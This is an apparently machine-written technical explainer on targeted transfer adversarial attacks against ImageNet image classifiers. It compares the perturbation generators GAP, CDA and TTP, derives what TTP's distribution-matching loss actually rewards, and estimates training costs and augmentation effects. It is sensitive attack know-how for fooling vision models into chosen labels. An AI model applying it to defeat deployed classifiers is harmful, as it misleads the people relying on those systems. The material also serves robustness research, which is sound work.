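# Perturbation generators trained for one target class by matching its feature distribution

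## Targeted transfer and perturbation generators

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most work in this field uses the ImageNet photograph collection, for which the list has 1,000 classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, called the target class. For example, a targeted attack could make a classifier label photographs of dogs, teapots and churches as "fire truck".

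A perturbation generator is a second neural network that takes in an image and returns an altered version in a single forward pass, with no search. Each generator described here serves one target class, so targeting both "goose" and "fire truck" requires training two. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the central example, TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations), which trains the generator until a classifier responds to altered images much as it does to real pictures of the target class. Two earlier generators, GAP and CDA, were trained directly to make the classifier predict the target label.

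### Budget, access and score

The perturbation budget ε limits how far any pixel value may move. With a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the changed one, and the left side is the largest change at any single pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, treats 16 as common practice, though several of the older experiments used 10.

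An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise or lower a chosen output. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit images and read the results, and often cannot do even that. A transfer attack gets around this limit by developing the images against an available classifier, the surrogate, and then trying them on an unseen model, one that played no part in making them. Papers also call the surrogate the source model, substitute model or discriminator. Many call the unseen model the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.

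The score for a targeted attack is the targeted success rate, the share of changed images that a model assigns to the target class. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, leave out the test images that belong to the target class already:

targeted success rate = (changed images from other classes that the model labels t) / (all images from other classes)

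Here t is the target class. Untargeted attacks are usually scored by the share of images whose label changes at all. That score is not comparable with the targeted one, and an attack can score high on one and very low on the other.

### Why one chosen class is harder

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first study of whether target labels transfer. The team took five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, altered the photographs against one classifier, and tested them on the other four. Untargeted attacks transferred easily. The second classifier labelled only 5% to 39% of the images correctly, depending on the pair, though the distortion was larger than a budget of 16 would allow. Targeted images from the same kind of attack "almost never" kept their target label on the second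 classifier. A large proportion kept it only when the team attacked several classifiers at once.

Weng and colleagues trained generators for eight target classes against VGG-19, an older classifier design, with a perturbation budget of 10. On average across three unseen models, about 44% of the images changed label, but only 1.55% were classified as the target class.

Targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones partly because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one. Another reason is that the gradients of different classifiers are roughly orthogonal, as Liu and colleagues found, so a small step that raises the surrogate's score for "fire truck" may not raise another model's. Naseer and colleagues attribute poor targeted transfer to attacks relying on class boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a classifier's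 answer switches from one label to another, which they say vary from model to model. That can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues also found that the boundaries of different classifiers align well with each other, and offered this as a partial reason why adversarial examples transfer at all.

Naseer and colleagues measured how well targeted attacks that work on one image at a time transfer to an unseen model. Their surrogate was VGG19-BN, a VGG network with batch normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network), and the unseen model was ResNet50, a newer design with connections that skip layers. For each of ten target classes, they altered 49,950 ImageNet validation images within a budget of 16. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many small gradient steps towards the target label and pulls the image back inside the budget after each step. It succeeded on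 95.67% of images against VGG19-BN and 0.30% against ResNet50. DIM (the diverse-inputs method) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each step, so that the result depends less on exactly how the surrogate handles pixel positions. It succeeded on 99.38% of images against VGG19-BN and 2.08% against ResNet50.

Naseer and colleagues ran the older attacks at default settings, so 0.30% and 2.08% describe those attacks as people then used them, not the upper limit of per-image search. An entrant's account in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) had also put targeted hit rates on a different model "close to zero", but with only 10 steps per image. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, objected that such tests generally stopped at 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack but far too few for a targeted one. Results in *Logit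 Margin Matters* (2023) support this objection. On one pairing of models, an attack that Zhao and colleagues recommend succeeded on 31.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On a harder pairing, its success rate rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%. Wang and colleagues now give targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones 10.

### Searching per image, or training once

PGD and DIM optimize a new perturbation from scratch for each image, so a 300-step attack takes 300 forward and backward passes through the surrogate per image. However, these attacks need no training data or extra network, and they can switch to another target class without extra computation.

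A generator shifts the computation to training. It alters thousands of source images, which may be photographs of any class or even paintings, while an optimiser adjusts its weights so that the surrogate gives the desired response. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) reported a generation time of 0.28 milliseconds per image.

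Training a generator can take a lot of compute. CDA's training against ordinary classifiers took ten passes over about 80,000 paintings, or about 800,000 image updates. A 300-step attack would reach the same number after roughly 2,700 images. This comparison is crude because the steps don't take equal compute, but it suggests that a generator saves compute when there are many images and few target classes. An attacker would need 1,000 generators to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Zhao and colleagues criticise the approach for the computation this requires.

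Generators may have an advantage besides speed. A per-image attack can exploit any quirk of the surrogate that works for one image, whereas a generator has to work across a whole collection with a single set of weights. This probably favours patterns related to the target class. Poursaeed and colleagues did see features resembling the target class in their perturbations.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

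A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Cross-entropy to a label t is −log p_t, using the natural logarithm. In the example it is 0.41 if t is the first class and 2.41 if t is the third. Minimising it pushes the probability of t towards 1.

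The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the target probability. Its size falls from 0.99 when p_t is 0.01 to 0.001 when p_t is 0.999, where progress nearly stops. Zhao and colleagues attribute some of the weakness of targeted attacks to this shrinking gradient, because the surrogate's probability soon approaches 1 while further optimisation could still make the image more effective against other models. They instead skip softmax and minimise −z_t, the negative of the target logit, whose gradient always has size 1.

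### GAP: cross-entropy to the target label

Poursaeed and colleagues built GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations), the first generator that adapts its perturbation to the input while respecting a fixed budget. A training step for a targeted attack goes as follows:

1. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x).
2. A scaling step shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the budget, multiplying it by min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖∞).
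3. The result is added to x, and clipping keeps every pixel value in the valid range. This gives the changed image x′.
4. A frozen, pretrained classifier turns x′ into class probabilities p(x′).
5. The loss compares these with the target label, and its gradient runs back through the classifier to update the generator's weights alone.

The targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy:

L_GAP = log( −log p_t(x′) )

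The outer logarithm doesn't change which outcomes count as better, but it divides the gradient by the cross-entropy. At a target probability of 0.9, plain cross-entropy gives a gradient of size 0.10, and dividing by the cross-entropy of 0.105 raises it to 0.95. So for a single image, the GAP loss as printed largely avoids the fading gradient that Zhao and colleagues describe. Later accounts tend to omit the outer logarithm. Weng and colleagues, for example, write GAP's loss as ordinary cross-entropy and tested it in that form.

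GAP worked well on the surrogate itself. With the Inception-v3 classifier and a budget of 10, it caused 89.1% of images to be classified as the target class across ten randomly chosen targets. Adding a single fixed pattern to every image succeeded 52.0% of the time on average, so adapting the perturbation to each image helped. However, the GAP paper tested transfer only with untargeted fixed patterns, so it did not establish whether a targeted perturbation would also make another classifier predict the chosen label.

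### CDA: relativistic cross-entropy

CDA, the usual label for the method of Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, keeps the frozen classifier and alters two things. The generator now outputs a whole image instead of a perturbation, and clipping forces each pixel value into the band the budget allows:

x′ = clip( min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)) )

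The other change is the loss. For untargeted attacks CDA uses relativistic cross-entropy, which applies softmax to the difference between the logits on the changed image, z(x′), and those on the clean image, z(x). With y as the original class, the generator maximises

L_CDA, untargeted = −log [ exp(z_y(x′) − z_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(z_k(x′) − z_k(x)) ]

The benefit appears at the start of training. If the classifier gives the original class a probability of 0.999 and the generator has changed nothing yet, ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of size 0.001 on that class's logit, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from. In the relativistic version, all the differences are zero, softmax spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 classes, and the gradient has size 0.999. With generators trained on paintings against a ResNet-152 surrogate, switching to the relativistic loss raised the share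 of changed labels from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

For targeted attacks the paper prints a different loss, which the generator minimises:

L_CDA, targeted = −log p_t(x′) − log p_y(x)

The second term contains only the clean image and the frozen classifier. The generator appears nowhere in it, so its gradient with respect to the generator's weights is zero. As printed, then, targeted CDA trains on plain cross-entropy to the target label, and the relativistic idea drops out. (Anyone reading the original should also know that its training algorithm swaps the equation numbers for the targeted and untargeted cases.)

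Weng and colleagues compared the two targeted losses, cross-entropy and the CDA version, in the same training set-up and found no significant difference. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, average success on unseen models was 12.7% for cross-entropy and 14.5% for the CDA version. With a VGG-19 surrogate, it was 1.55% and 1.47%. Repeated runs of the same objective would be expected to differ by similar amounts. GAP and CDA were also close in the VGG19-BN to ResNet50 test of Naseer and colleagues, reaching 15.83% and 16.22%.

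However, CDA led by 54.28% to 47.85% when DenseNet121 was the surrogate and ResNet50 was still the unseen model. A term with no gradient cannot explain a six-point gap. The different ways of enforcing the budget might explain it, or the code behind the comparison may not match the printed loss.

GAP and CDA both beat DIM's 2.08% by a wide margin on the same VGG19-BN to ResNet50 test, which is why TTP used them as baselines. Both are now outdated. In an untargeted comparison on pictures of birds, aircraft and cars, *NAT* (2025) reports that they cut average accuracy from about 91% to about 70%, while a newer generator cut it to 41%.

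The terminology in these papers can be misleading. In an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator and a discriminator train against each other, and the discriminator learns to distinguish real images from fake ones. In CDA and TTP, the "discriminator" is usually a pretrained classifier with fixed weights that outputs class scores. Training doesn't directly reward realism, and only the perturbation budget keeps the changed image close to the original. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a GAN-style loss and got worse results. Despite these differences, Zhao and colleagues describe TTP as training GANs.

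### Comparing whole outputs

Cross-entropy to a label depends only on the probability of the target class. Two images can have the same target-class probability even when the classifier distributes the remaining probability differently among the other classes. TTP instead compares complete outputs, which requires two further measures.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

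D(P‖Q) = Σ_j P_j log(P_j / Q_j)

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), D(P‖Q) is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37, while D(Q‖P) is about 0.51. Because the order matters, TTP adds the two directions, which here gives 0.88. If P puts all its probability on class t, D(P‖Q) reduces to −log Q_t, which is the cross-entropy to that label.

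Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. Two outputs can have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 and still have a nonzero KL divergence. For example, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) doesn't change their direction, but it raises the first class's softmax probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

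## Matching the surrogate's response to the target class

TTP keeps most of CDA's set-up. The main difference is the loss, which compares the surrogate's output on a perturbed image with its output on a real photograph of the target class, such as goose, rather than with a label. Training therefore needs target-class images as well as source images.

### One training step

For the target class "goose", Naseer and colleagues train the generator by repeating these steps:

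1. Draw a random batch of source images and, separately, a random batch of goose photographs.
2. Make augmented copies of the source images, for example by rotating, cropping or recolouring them. (These copies serve the other two parts of TTP's loss, which the next section covers.)
3. Run the source images and their copies through the generator, which outputs a new picture for each.
4. Blur each output slightly with a fixed 3×3 Gaussian kernel.
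5. Clip the result so that no pixel value differs from the input picture by more than the budget.
6. Pass the changed images and the goose photographs through the frozen surrogate.
7. Compute the loss and update the generator's weights to reduce it.

The goose photographs go through the surrogate only. The generator never receives them, and nothing alters them.

The generator, defined in *generators.py*, shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height, processes it in six residual blocks (pairs of convolution layers that add their result to their input), and enlarges it to full size. A final tanh function keeps every output value between black and white. Naseer and colleagues used the same architecture for GAP and CDA, so the generator's design doesn't explain the differences in their results.

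### Smoothing and clipping

TTP's formula for the changed image is CDA's with a blur added:

x′ = clip( min(x + ε, max(W ∗ G(x), x − ε)) )

Here G(x) is the generator's output and W ∗ is the blur. Suppose a pixel has value 100 and the budget is 16, so the allowed range is 84 to 116. If the blurred output at that pixel is 180, the inner maximum is max(180, 84) = 180, and the minimum is min(116, 180) = 116. A blurred output of 30 becomes 84, and one of 95 stays at 95. The outer clip, which keeps values between 0 and 255, changes nothing with this generator because the source image and the generator's output already lie in that range.

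Only pixels whose blurred output falls inside the band contribute gradient to that step's update. If a clipped pixel's output moves from 180 to 179, the changed image still has 116 there, so the loss doesn't change.

GAP scales the whole perturbation, so if the largest change is 80, reducing it to 16 also shrinks a change of 10 elsewhere in the picture to 2. Clipping reduces the 80 to 16 but leaves the 10 unchanged, so a clipped perturbation tends to use more of its budget.

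The budget appears nowhere else in the generator's computation, so an attacker can train at one budget and attack at another. TTP's training script, *train.py*, defaults to a budget of 10, while most of the published tests use 16.

The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. *train.py* sets the standard deviation to one pixel, which gives weights of about 0.204 for the centre, 0.124 for each neighbour directly above, below or beside it, and 0.075 for each corner. A checkerboard of single pixels loses over 99% of its contrast, and stripes one pixel wide lose about 90%. Broad shapes barely change. Naseer and colleagues include the blur to discourage redundant fine detail, which they say helps the generator reach a more meaningful solution.

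The blur has to come before the clipping. If it came afterwards, it would also blur the source image and could change pixels by more than the budget of 16. For instance, a black pixel at the edge of a white area would go from 0 to about 70. TTP blurs first, so the changed image stays sharp, because wherever the clipping takes effect, the result is the original pixel value plus or minus 16.

### Training data and cost

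Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 random source images and 1,300 images of the target class, all from the ImageNet training set. They trained each generator for 20 epochs (passes through the source images) with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The defaults in *train.py* are a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 20. For ImageNet classes with fewer than 1,300 training images, the script uses only the first 1,000, probably because 1,000 and 1,300 are both divisible by 20.

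The choice of source images seems to matter little. With VGG19-BN as the surrogate and ResNet50 as the unseen model, generators trained on paintings succeeded on 42.90% of images, compared with 45.87% for generators trained on ImageNet photographs. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, the generators trained on paintings did slightly better, at 71.35% to 68.72%. Weng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained generators with cross-entropy against ResNet-50. Average success on unseen models was 12.7% after training on ImageNet and 13.7% after training on COCO, another photograph collection. They also found that as few as 100 training images were enough for high success on the surrogate, but they didn't test transfer with so few.

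Training one generator takes 50,000 steps with batches of 20 source images, or 1 million source images in total. *train.py* makes two augmented copies of each source image, so the generator processes 3 million images. The surrogate processes those 3 million plus 1 million target-class images. There are only 1,300 target-class images, so each one appears about 770 times.

A 300-step attack on 10,000 images also takes 3 million forward and backward passes through the surrogate. This comparison leaves out the generator, which accounts for most of the computation. Its layer sizes imply about 27 billion multiplications per forward pass on a 224×224 image, against roughly 4 billion for ResNet50. Counting both networks, training one generator takes about as much computation as a 300-step attack on 75,000 images. By this estimate, attacking each of the 49,950 validation images in the main test separately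 would have taken less computation than training a generator, if there were only one target class. Shorter training may be enough, though, since in one test TTP beat GAP and CDA after one epoch of training to their 20.

Training a separate generator for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1 billion source images, 3 billion images passed through the generators and 50 million update steps. Storage is a smaller problem. Each generator has about 7.8 million weights, or 31 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a full set would need about 31 gigabytes. Naseer and colleagues trained generators for 100 target classes with ResNet50 as the surrogate, but for only ten with the other surrogates. One network can instead serve many classes if it receives the target label as an extra input. Weng and colleagues describe an early version, GAP++, from 2019.

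### The distribution-matching loss

Write p_i for the surrogate's softmax output on the i-th changed image in a batch, and q_i for its output on the i-th target-class image. Each is a list of probabilities, one per class, and p_ij is the probability of class j. With N images in the batch, the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence are

D(P′‖Q) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

D(Q‖P′) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j q_ij log(q_ij / p_ij)

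and the distribution-matching loss is their sum:

L = D(P′‖Q) + D(Q‖P′) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij) log(p_ij / q_ij)

Statisticians call this sum the Jeffreys divergence. If the surrogate was trained on ImageNet labels, j runs over the 1,000 classes. If it was trained without labels, j runs over the features in its last layer, which softmax also turns into numbers that add up to 1.

The word "distribution" can mean two things here. The surrogate's output on a single image is a distribution over classes, and its outputs across a collection of images also form a distribution, for example how many goose photographs get 95% for "goose" and how many get 60%. Naseer and colleagues describe their aim in the second sense, as moving the distribution of changed images closer to that of the target class. But the formula compares the output for changed image i with the output for target-class image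 i, then averages over the pairs. Weng and colleagues' survey describes the loss as acting on "label distribution", which is closer to the formula.

The pairs are also arbitrary. *train.py* shuffles the source images and the target-class images separately, so a photograph of a teapot may be paired with one goose in the first epoch and a different goose in the second. Over 20 epochs, each source image is paired with at most 20 of the 1,300 target-class images.

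### What the loss rewards

The generator receives only the source image, so it can't adjust the surrogate's output on the changed image to suit the particular partner it is randomly paired with. The best it can do is minimise the average loss over all possible partners. Naseer and colleagues don't discuss this consequence of random pairing, but it follows from the formula.

Let E stand for the average over target-class images. For the direction D(Q‖P′), the average is

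E[D(q‖p)] = −Σ_j a_j log p_j + constant, where a_j = E[q_j]

This is again cross-entropy, but with the arithmetic mean a of the target-class outputs in place of a label. It is lowest when p equals a.

For the direction D(P′‖Q), the average is

E[D(p‖q)] = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / g_j) + constant, where g_j = exp(E[log q_j]) / Σ_k exp(E[log q_k])

Here g is the normalised geometric mean, found by taking the geometric mean of each class's probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This average is lowest when p equals g.

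Adding the two gives

average loss = D(a‖p) + D(p‖g) + constant

Veldhuis (2002), in *The Centroid of the Symmetrical Kullback–Leibler Distance*, derived the same decomposition while working on speech spectra. Nielsen (2013), in *On the symmetrical Kullback-Leibler Jeffreys centroids*, points out that the sum has a single lowest point because the divergence is convex. This point, the Jeffreys centroid, has no closed formula for outputs of this kind, according to Nielsen (2024), in *Fast proxy centers for Jeffreys centroids*, but it is easy to find numerically. Veldhuis reports that it usually lies close to, but not exactly on, the straight line between a and g.

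Neither a nor g depends on the source image, so the best possible output is the same for a teapot, a church and a dog. In effect, the distribution-matching loss trains the generator towards one fixed soft label, which spreads its probability over several classes. The augmentation loss uses the same formula and the same target-class images, so the same output minimizes it.

If this is right, the 1,300 target-class images affect training only through two lists of 1,000 numbers, a and g. An attacker could compute both lists once, before training, and discard the images. The gradient would be the same on average but less noisy, and the surrogate would process a quarter fewer images. Naseer and colleagues didn't try this, but it would be an easy way to check the argument.

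The derivation describes what the loss favours, but a real generator may not achieve it. The generator has a limited perturbation budget and one set of weights for all images, so some outputs will fall short of the centroid. The published results report only the top label, so they can't show how closely the outputs cluster around the centroid. Measured by top label, TTP succeeded on 98.54% of images against its own surrogate, VGG19-BN, nearly the same as GAP's 98.23%.

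### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes, with the target class first, and only two target-class images. The surrogate outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for the first image and (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) for the second.

The arithmetic mean is (0.75, 0.09, 0.16). The geometric mean for each class is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which gives 0.735, 0.089 and 0.077. Dividing these by their sum, 0.902, gives (0.815, 0.099, 0.086). The Jeffreys centroid, found numerically, is about (0.785, 0.095, 0.120).

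A generator that gives every changed image the centroid as its output has an average loss of 0.21. A second generator reproduces the distribution of target-class outputs exactly, with half of its outputs equal to (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and half equal to (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). Under random pairing, each of its outputs is paired with an identical target-class output half the time, for a loss of zero, and with the other target-class output half the time, for a loss of 0.88. Its average loss is therefore 0.44, more than twice that of the first generator, even though the first produces none of the variation in the target class.

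The arithmetic and geometric means differ most when a few target-class images are unusual. Suppose there are two classes, and the surrogate outputs (0.999, 0.001) for 95% of goose photographs and (0.10, 0.90) for the other 5%, perhaps because the goose is small or half hidden. The arithmetic mean is (0.954, 0.046), and the geometric mean is (0.998, 0.002). The odd photographs raise the second class's probability from 0.001 to 0.046 in the arithmetic mean, but only to 0.002 in the geometric mean, because the 0.001 from the other 95% keeps it low. The centroid lies between the two means, at about (0.986, 0.014).

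This second case is probably closer to practice, since the target-class images come from ImageNet's training set and most surrogates were trained on those images. The soft label is then close to the ordinary label "goose", so TTP's loss resembles cross-entropy more than its name suggests.

The resemblance is strongest at the start of training. In the three-class example, when the surrogate confidently assigns a source image to the third class, with output (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), the gradient on the target logit has size 0.749 from D(Q‖P′) and only 0.009 from D(P′‖Q). So nearly all of the early push towards the target class comes from cross-entropy to the arithmetic mean.

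The two losses differ later on. Cross-entropy to a label always favours a higher target probability, whereas TTP's loss is lowest at the centroid, so its gradient lowers the target probability once it passes that point. If cross-entropy's fading gradient hurts transfer, as Zhao and colleagues argue, TTP's loss should transfer even worse, because it stops raising the target probability earlier. But in the ablation, the distribution-matching loss alone gave more than twice the transfer of GAP and CDA, so a longer-lasting push on the target logit can't explain the improvement.

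The probabilities the surrogate assigns to the other classes might matter. A surrogate may give goose photographs a small probability of being black swans and almost none of being fire trucks, and a changed image has to produce a similar mix to minimize the loss. Matching this mix may require more goose-like features than matching the label alone. This is a guess, because the ablation had no run with a fixed soft label, which would separate the effect of the mix from the effect of using real images.

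### Matching whole distributions instead

Other losses do compare collections of outputs as wholes. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. If u and u₂ are the outputs on two randomly chosen changed images, and v and v₂ are the outputs on two randomly chosen target-class images, then

MMD² = E[k(u, u₂)] + E[k(v, v₂)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

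where E is now the average over all these random choices. MMD therefore compares the average similarity within each collection to the average similarity between them, as *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) explains. With a suitable kernel, called a characteristic kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The term E[k(u, u₂)] matters here because it grows when the changed images produce similar outputs. TTP's distribution-matching loss has no such term. It only compares changed images with target-class images, so it doesn't penalize the generator for making every changed image produce the same output. The usual sample estimate of MMD, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), averages over every pair of different items within each collection. For a batch of 20 changed images, this includes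 190 pairs that TTP's loss doesn't use.

The kernel must be chosen carefully. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian kernel as characteristic and the linear kernel, which is the dot product, as not characteristic. With a linear kernel, MMD measures only the distance between the two means, so a generator could bring it to zero by making every image's features equal to a, the arithmetic mean of the target class's features.

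The table below lists scores for three generators on the three-class example. MMD uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−10 d²), where d is the distance between two outputs.

| Outputs on the changed images | Distribution-matching loss | Cross-entropy to the target label | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the centroid, (0.785, 0.095, 0.120) | **0.21** | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Half at each of the two target-class outputs | 0.44 | 0.31 | **0** |
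| All at (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | 1.39 | **0.002** | 0.67 |

Minimising each loss produces a different generator. Cross-entropy is lowest when the surrogate is nearly certain of the target class, MMD when the surrogate's responses exactly reproduce the target class's variety, and TTP's loss when the surrogate gives a single compromise response.

The compromise is probably more useful to an attacker than an exact copy. If the surrogate mislabels 5% of real goose photographs, a generator that matched the distribution of outputs perfectly would also leave 5% of its changed images classified as something other than goose. The centroid avoids those failures in both examples above because it gives the target class a clear majority. So the lack of a true distribution match doesn't make TTP a worse attack, but it is a reason to doubt that such a match explains TTP's success. The only part of TTP's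 loss that compares different changed images with one another is the neighbourhood-similarity loss.

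## Augmented copies and similarity within a batch

TTP's other two losses use augmented copies of the source images. The augmentation loss compares the surrogate's output on each changed copy with its output on a target-class image. The neighbourhood-similarity loss measures how similar the surrogate's outputs are to one another across a batch of changed images, and penalises the generator if the pattern differs from that in a batch of target-class images.

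### The augmentation loss

Naseer and colleagues make each copy by randomly rotating the source image, cropping and resizing it, flipping it left to right, shifting its colours or turning it grey. The copy x̃ then goes through the generator like any other picture. The budget applies to the distance from the copy, not from the original:

‖x̃′ − x̃‖∞ ≤ ε

where x̃′ is the changed copy. If brightening raises a pixel from 100 to 130, for example, a budget of 16 allows the changed copy up to 146 there, which is 46 away from the original. This breaks no rule, because the copy is an input picture in its own right and the attacker never compares it with the original.

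Write p̃_i for the surrogate's softmax output on the i-th changed copy and q_i, as before, for its output on the i-th target-class image. The augmentation loss is

L_aug = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (p̃_ij − q_ij) log(p̃_ij / q_ij)

which is the distribution-matching loss with p̃ in place of p.

The target-class images are not augmented. The surrogate is probably less certain about a rotated grey goose than about an ordinary one, so augmenting the goose photographs would lower the probability of "goose" in both means, and so in the centroid that the loss favours. With ordinary goose photographs as the reference, the loss trains the generator to make the surrogate respond the same way to a perturbed teapot whether it is rotated and grey or upright and in colour.

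The paper describes only one augmented copy per source image, but *train.py* makes two. One is rotated, and the other goes through a separate set of random changes. The script pairs the source image and both copies with the same target-class image and adds the three divergences with equal weight, so two of the three divergence terms come from augmented copies.

### Transforming before or after the change

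DIM, the per-image attack that resizes and pads at random, also relies on transformed pictures, but it transforms the image after changing it. Let T be a transformation, A the generator followed by clipping, and f the surrogate. TTP computes its augmentation loss on

f( A( T(x) ) )

whereas a DIM-style loss for a generator would use

f( T( A(x) ) )

In the second version, the perturbation is rotated with the picture. If the generator has added goose heads to a teapot, they are rotated too, and the loss is low only if the surrogate still recognises them at the new angle. In TTP's version, the picture is rotated before the generator receives it and the perturbation is never rotated, so the generator can add upright goose heads to a rotated teapot.

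The two versions agree only if perturbing a rotated picture gives the same result as rotating a perturbed one. Ordinary convolution layers don't guarantee this for rotations, flips or colour changes. TTP's augmentation therefore rewards a generator for handling unusual inputs, not for making perturbations that survive a transformation. TTAA, a later generator from Wang's *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), does alter the perturbation during training, by randomly dropping parts of it.

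### Results for each target class

Naseer and colleagues trained generators for ten target classes against ResNet50, with and without augmentation, and tested them on two unseen models, an ordinary VGG16 and a VGG16 trained on stylised images (ImageNet photographs repainted with the textures of artworks). The budget was 16, and each figure is the targeted success rate on 49,950 validation images.

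| Target class | VGG16, no augmentation | VGG16, augmentation | Stylised VGG16, no augmentation | Stylised VGG16, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 56.5% | 56.7% | 1.61% | 1.30% |
| Goose | 80.9% | 84.1% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| French bulldog | 49.0% | 63.7% | 0.50% | 11.6% |
| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| Cannon | 61.9% | 79.5% | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Fire truck | 82.9% | 91.5% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
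| Model T | 56.5% | 76.5% | 5.8% | 20.5% |
| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% | 6.2% | 35.4% |
| Street sign | 72.9% | 80.8% | 19.2% | 30.9% |
| **Average** | **63.5%** | **78.8%** | **17.8%** | **30.3%** |

The average rises by 15.3 points on the ordinary VGG16 and by 12.5 points on the stylised one. The gains are very uneven across classes. On the ordinary model, hippopotamus and snowmobile account for just over half of the total gain, and the median class gains about 12 points.

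Augmentation and training against several surrogates at once lower the success rate for some targets in Naseer and colleagues' results, although they write that these techniques "increase the adversarial effect for every target". On the stylised VGG16, augmentation lowers the rate for grey owl from 1.61% to 1.30% and for parachute from 36.2% to 33.2%. Replacing ResNet50 with several surrogates slightly lowers the rate for French bulldog on both models, for example from 63.7% to 63.3% on the ordinary VGG16.

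With almost 50,000 test images, the random choice of images could change the difference between two success rates by a few tenths of a point. That is enough to explain the gains of 0.2 and 0.4 points for grey owl and parachute on the ordinary VGG16, but not parachute's loss of 3 points on the stylised VGG16. Retraining the same generator from different random weights might cause a change that large, but we can't tell because the table gives only one figure for each class and condition.

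On the ordinary model, parachute started at 89.4%, so it had little room to improve. Grey owl started at 56.5% and still gained almost nothing. Across the ten classes, the gains on the two models correlate at about 0.64, so augmentation tends to help the same classes on both. But both models are VGG16 networks, so this is weaker evidence than it would be with two unrelated designs.

Augmentation may also not account for the whole gain. The neighbourhood-similarity loss, as the paper defines it, needs augmented copies, so the generators trained without augmentation can't have used it in that form. Naseer and colleagues don't say whether the generators trained with augmentation did. If they did, the gains of 15.3 and 12.5 points include the effect of that loss as well as that of augmentation.

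### Why augmentation might help

Naseer and colleagues build on work by Ilyas and colleagues, which explained adversarial examples as images that contain features of the attacker's target class. An unseen model may process those features differently from the surrogate, layer by layer, and lose them. Naseer and colleagues think that training on augmented copies leads the generator to produce features that survive transformation, and that such features are also more likely to survive processing in another network.

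This explanation has two gaps. First, as shown above, TTP never transforms the perturbation, so the loss doesn't directly select for patterns that survive being rotated or recoloured. Second, the meaning of "transformation" changes partway through the argument. Rotating a photograph and passing it through a different convolution layer are both transformations mathematically, but a pattern robust to one is not obviously robust to the other.

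The explanation could still be right indirectly. A generator trained on augmented copies has to handle upright, rotated, cropped and grey pictures with a single set of weights, and the easiest way may be to add strong target-class features that work on almost any background. A generator trained only on ordinary photographs could instead learn to use details of the source image, for example by turning an existing patch of orange into part of a goose's beak. Such changes might depend more on the particular surrogate.

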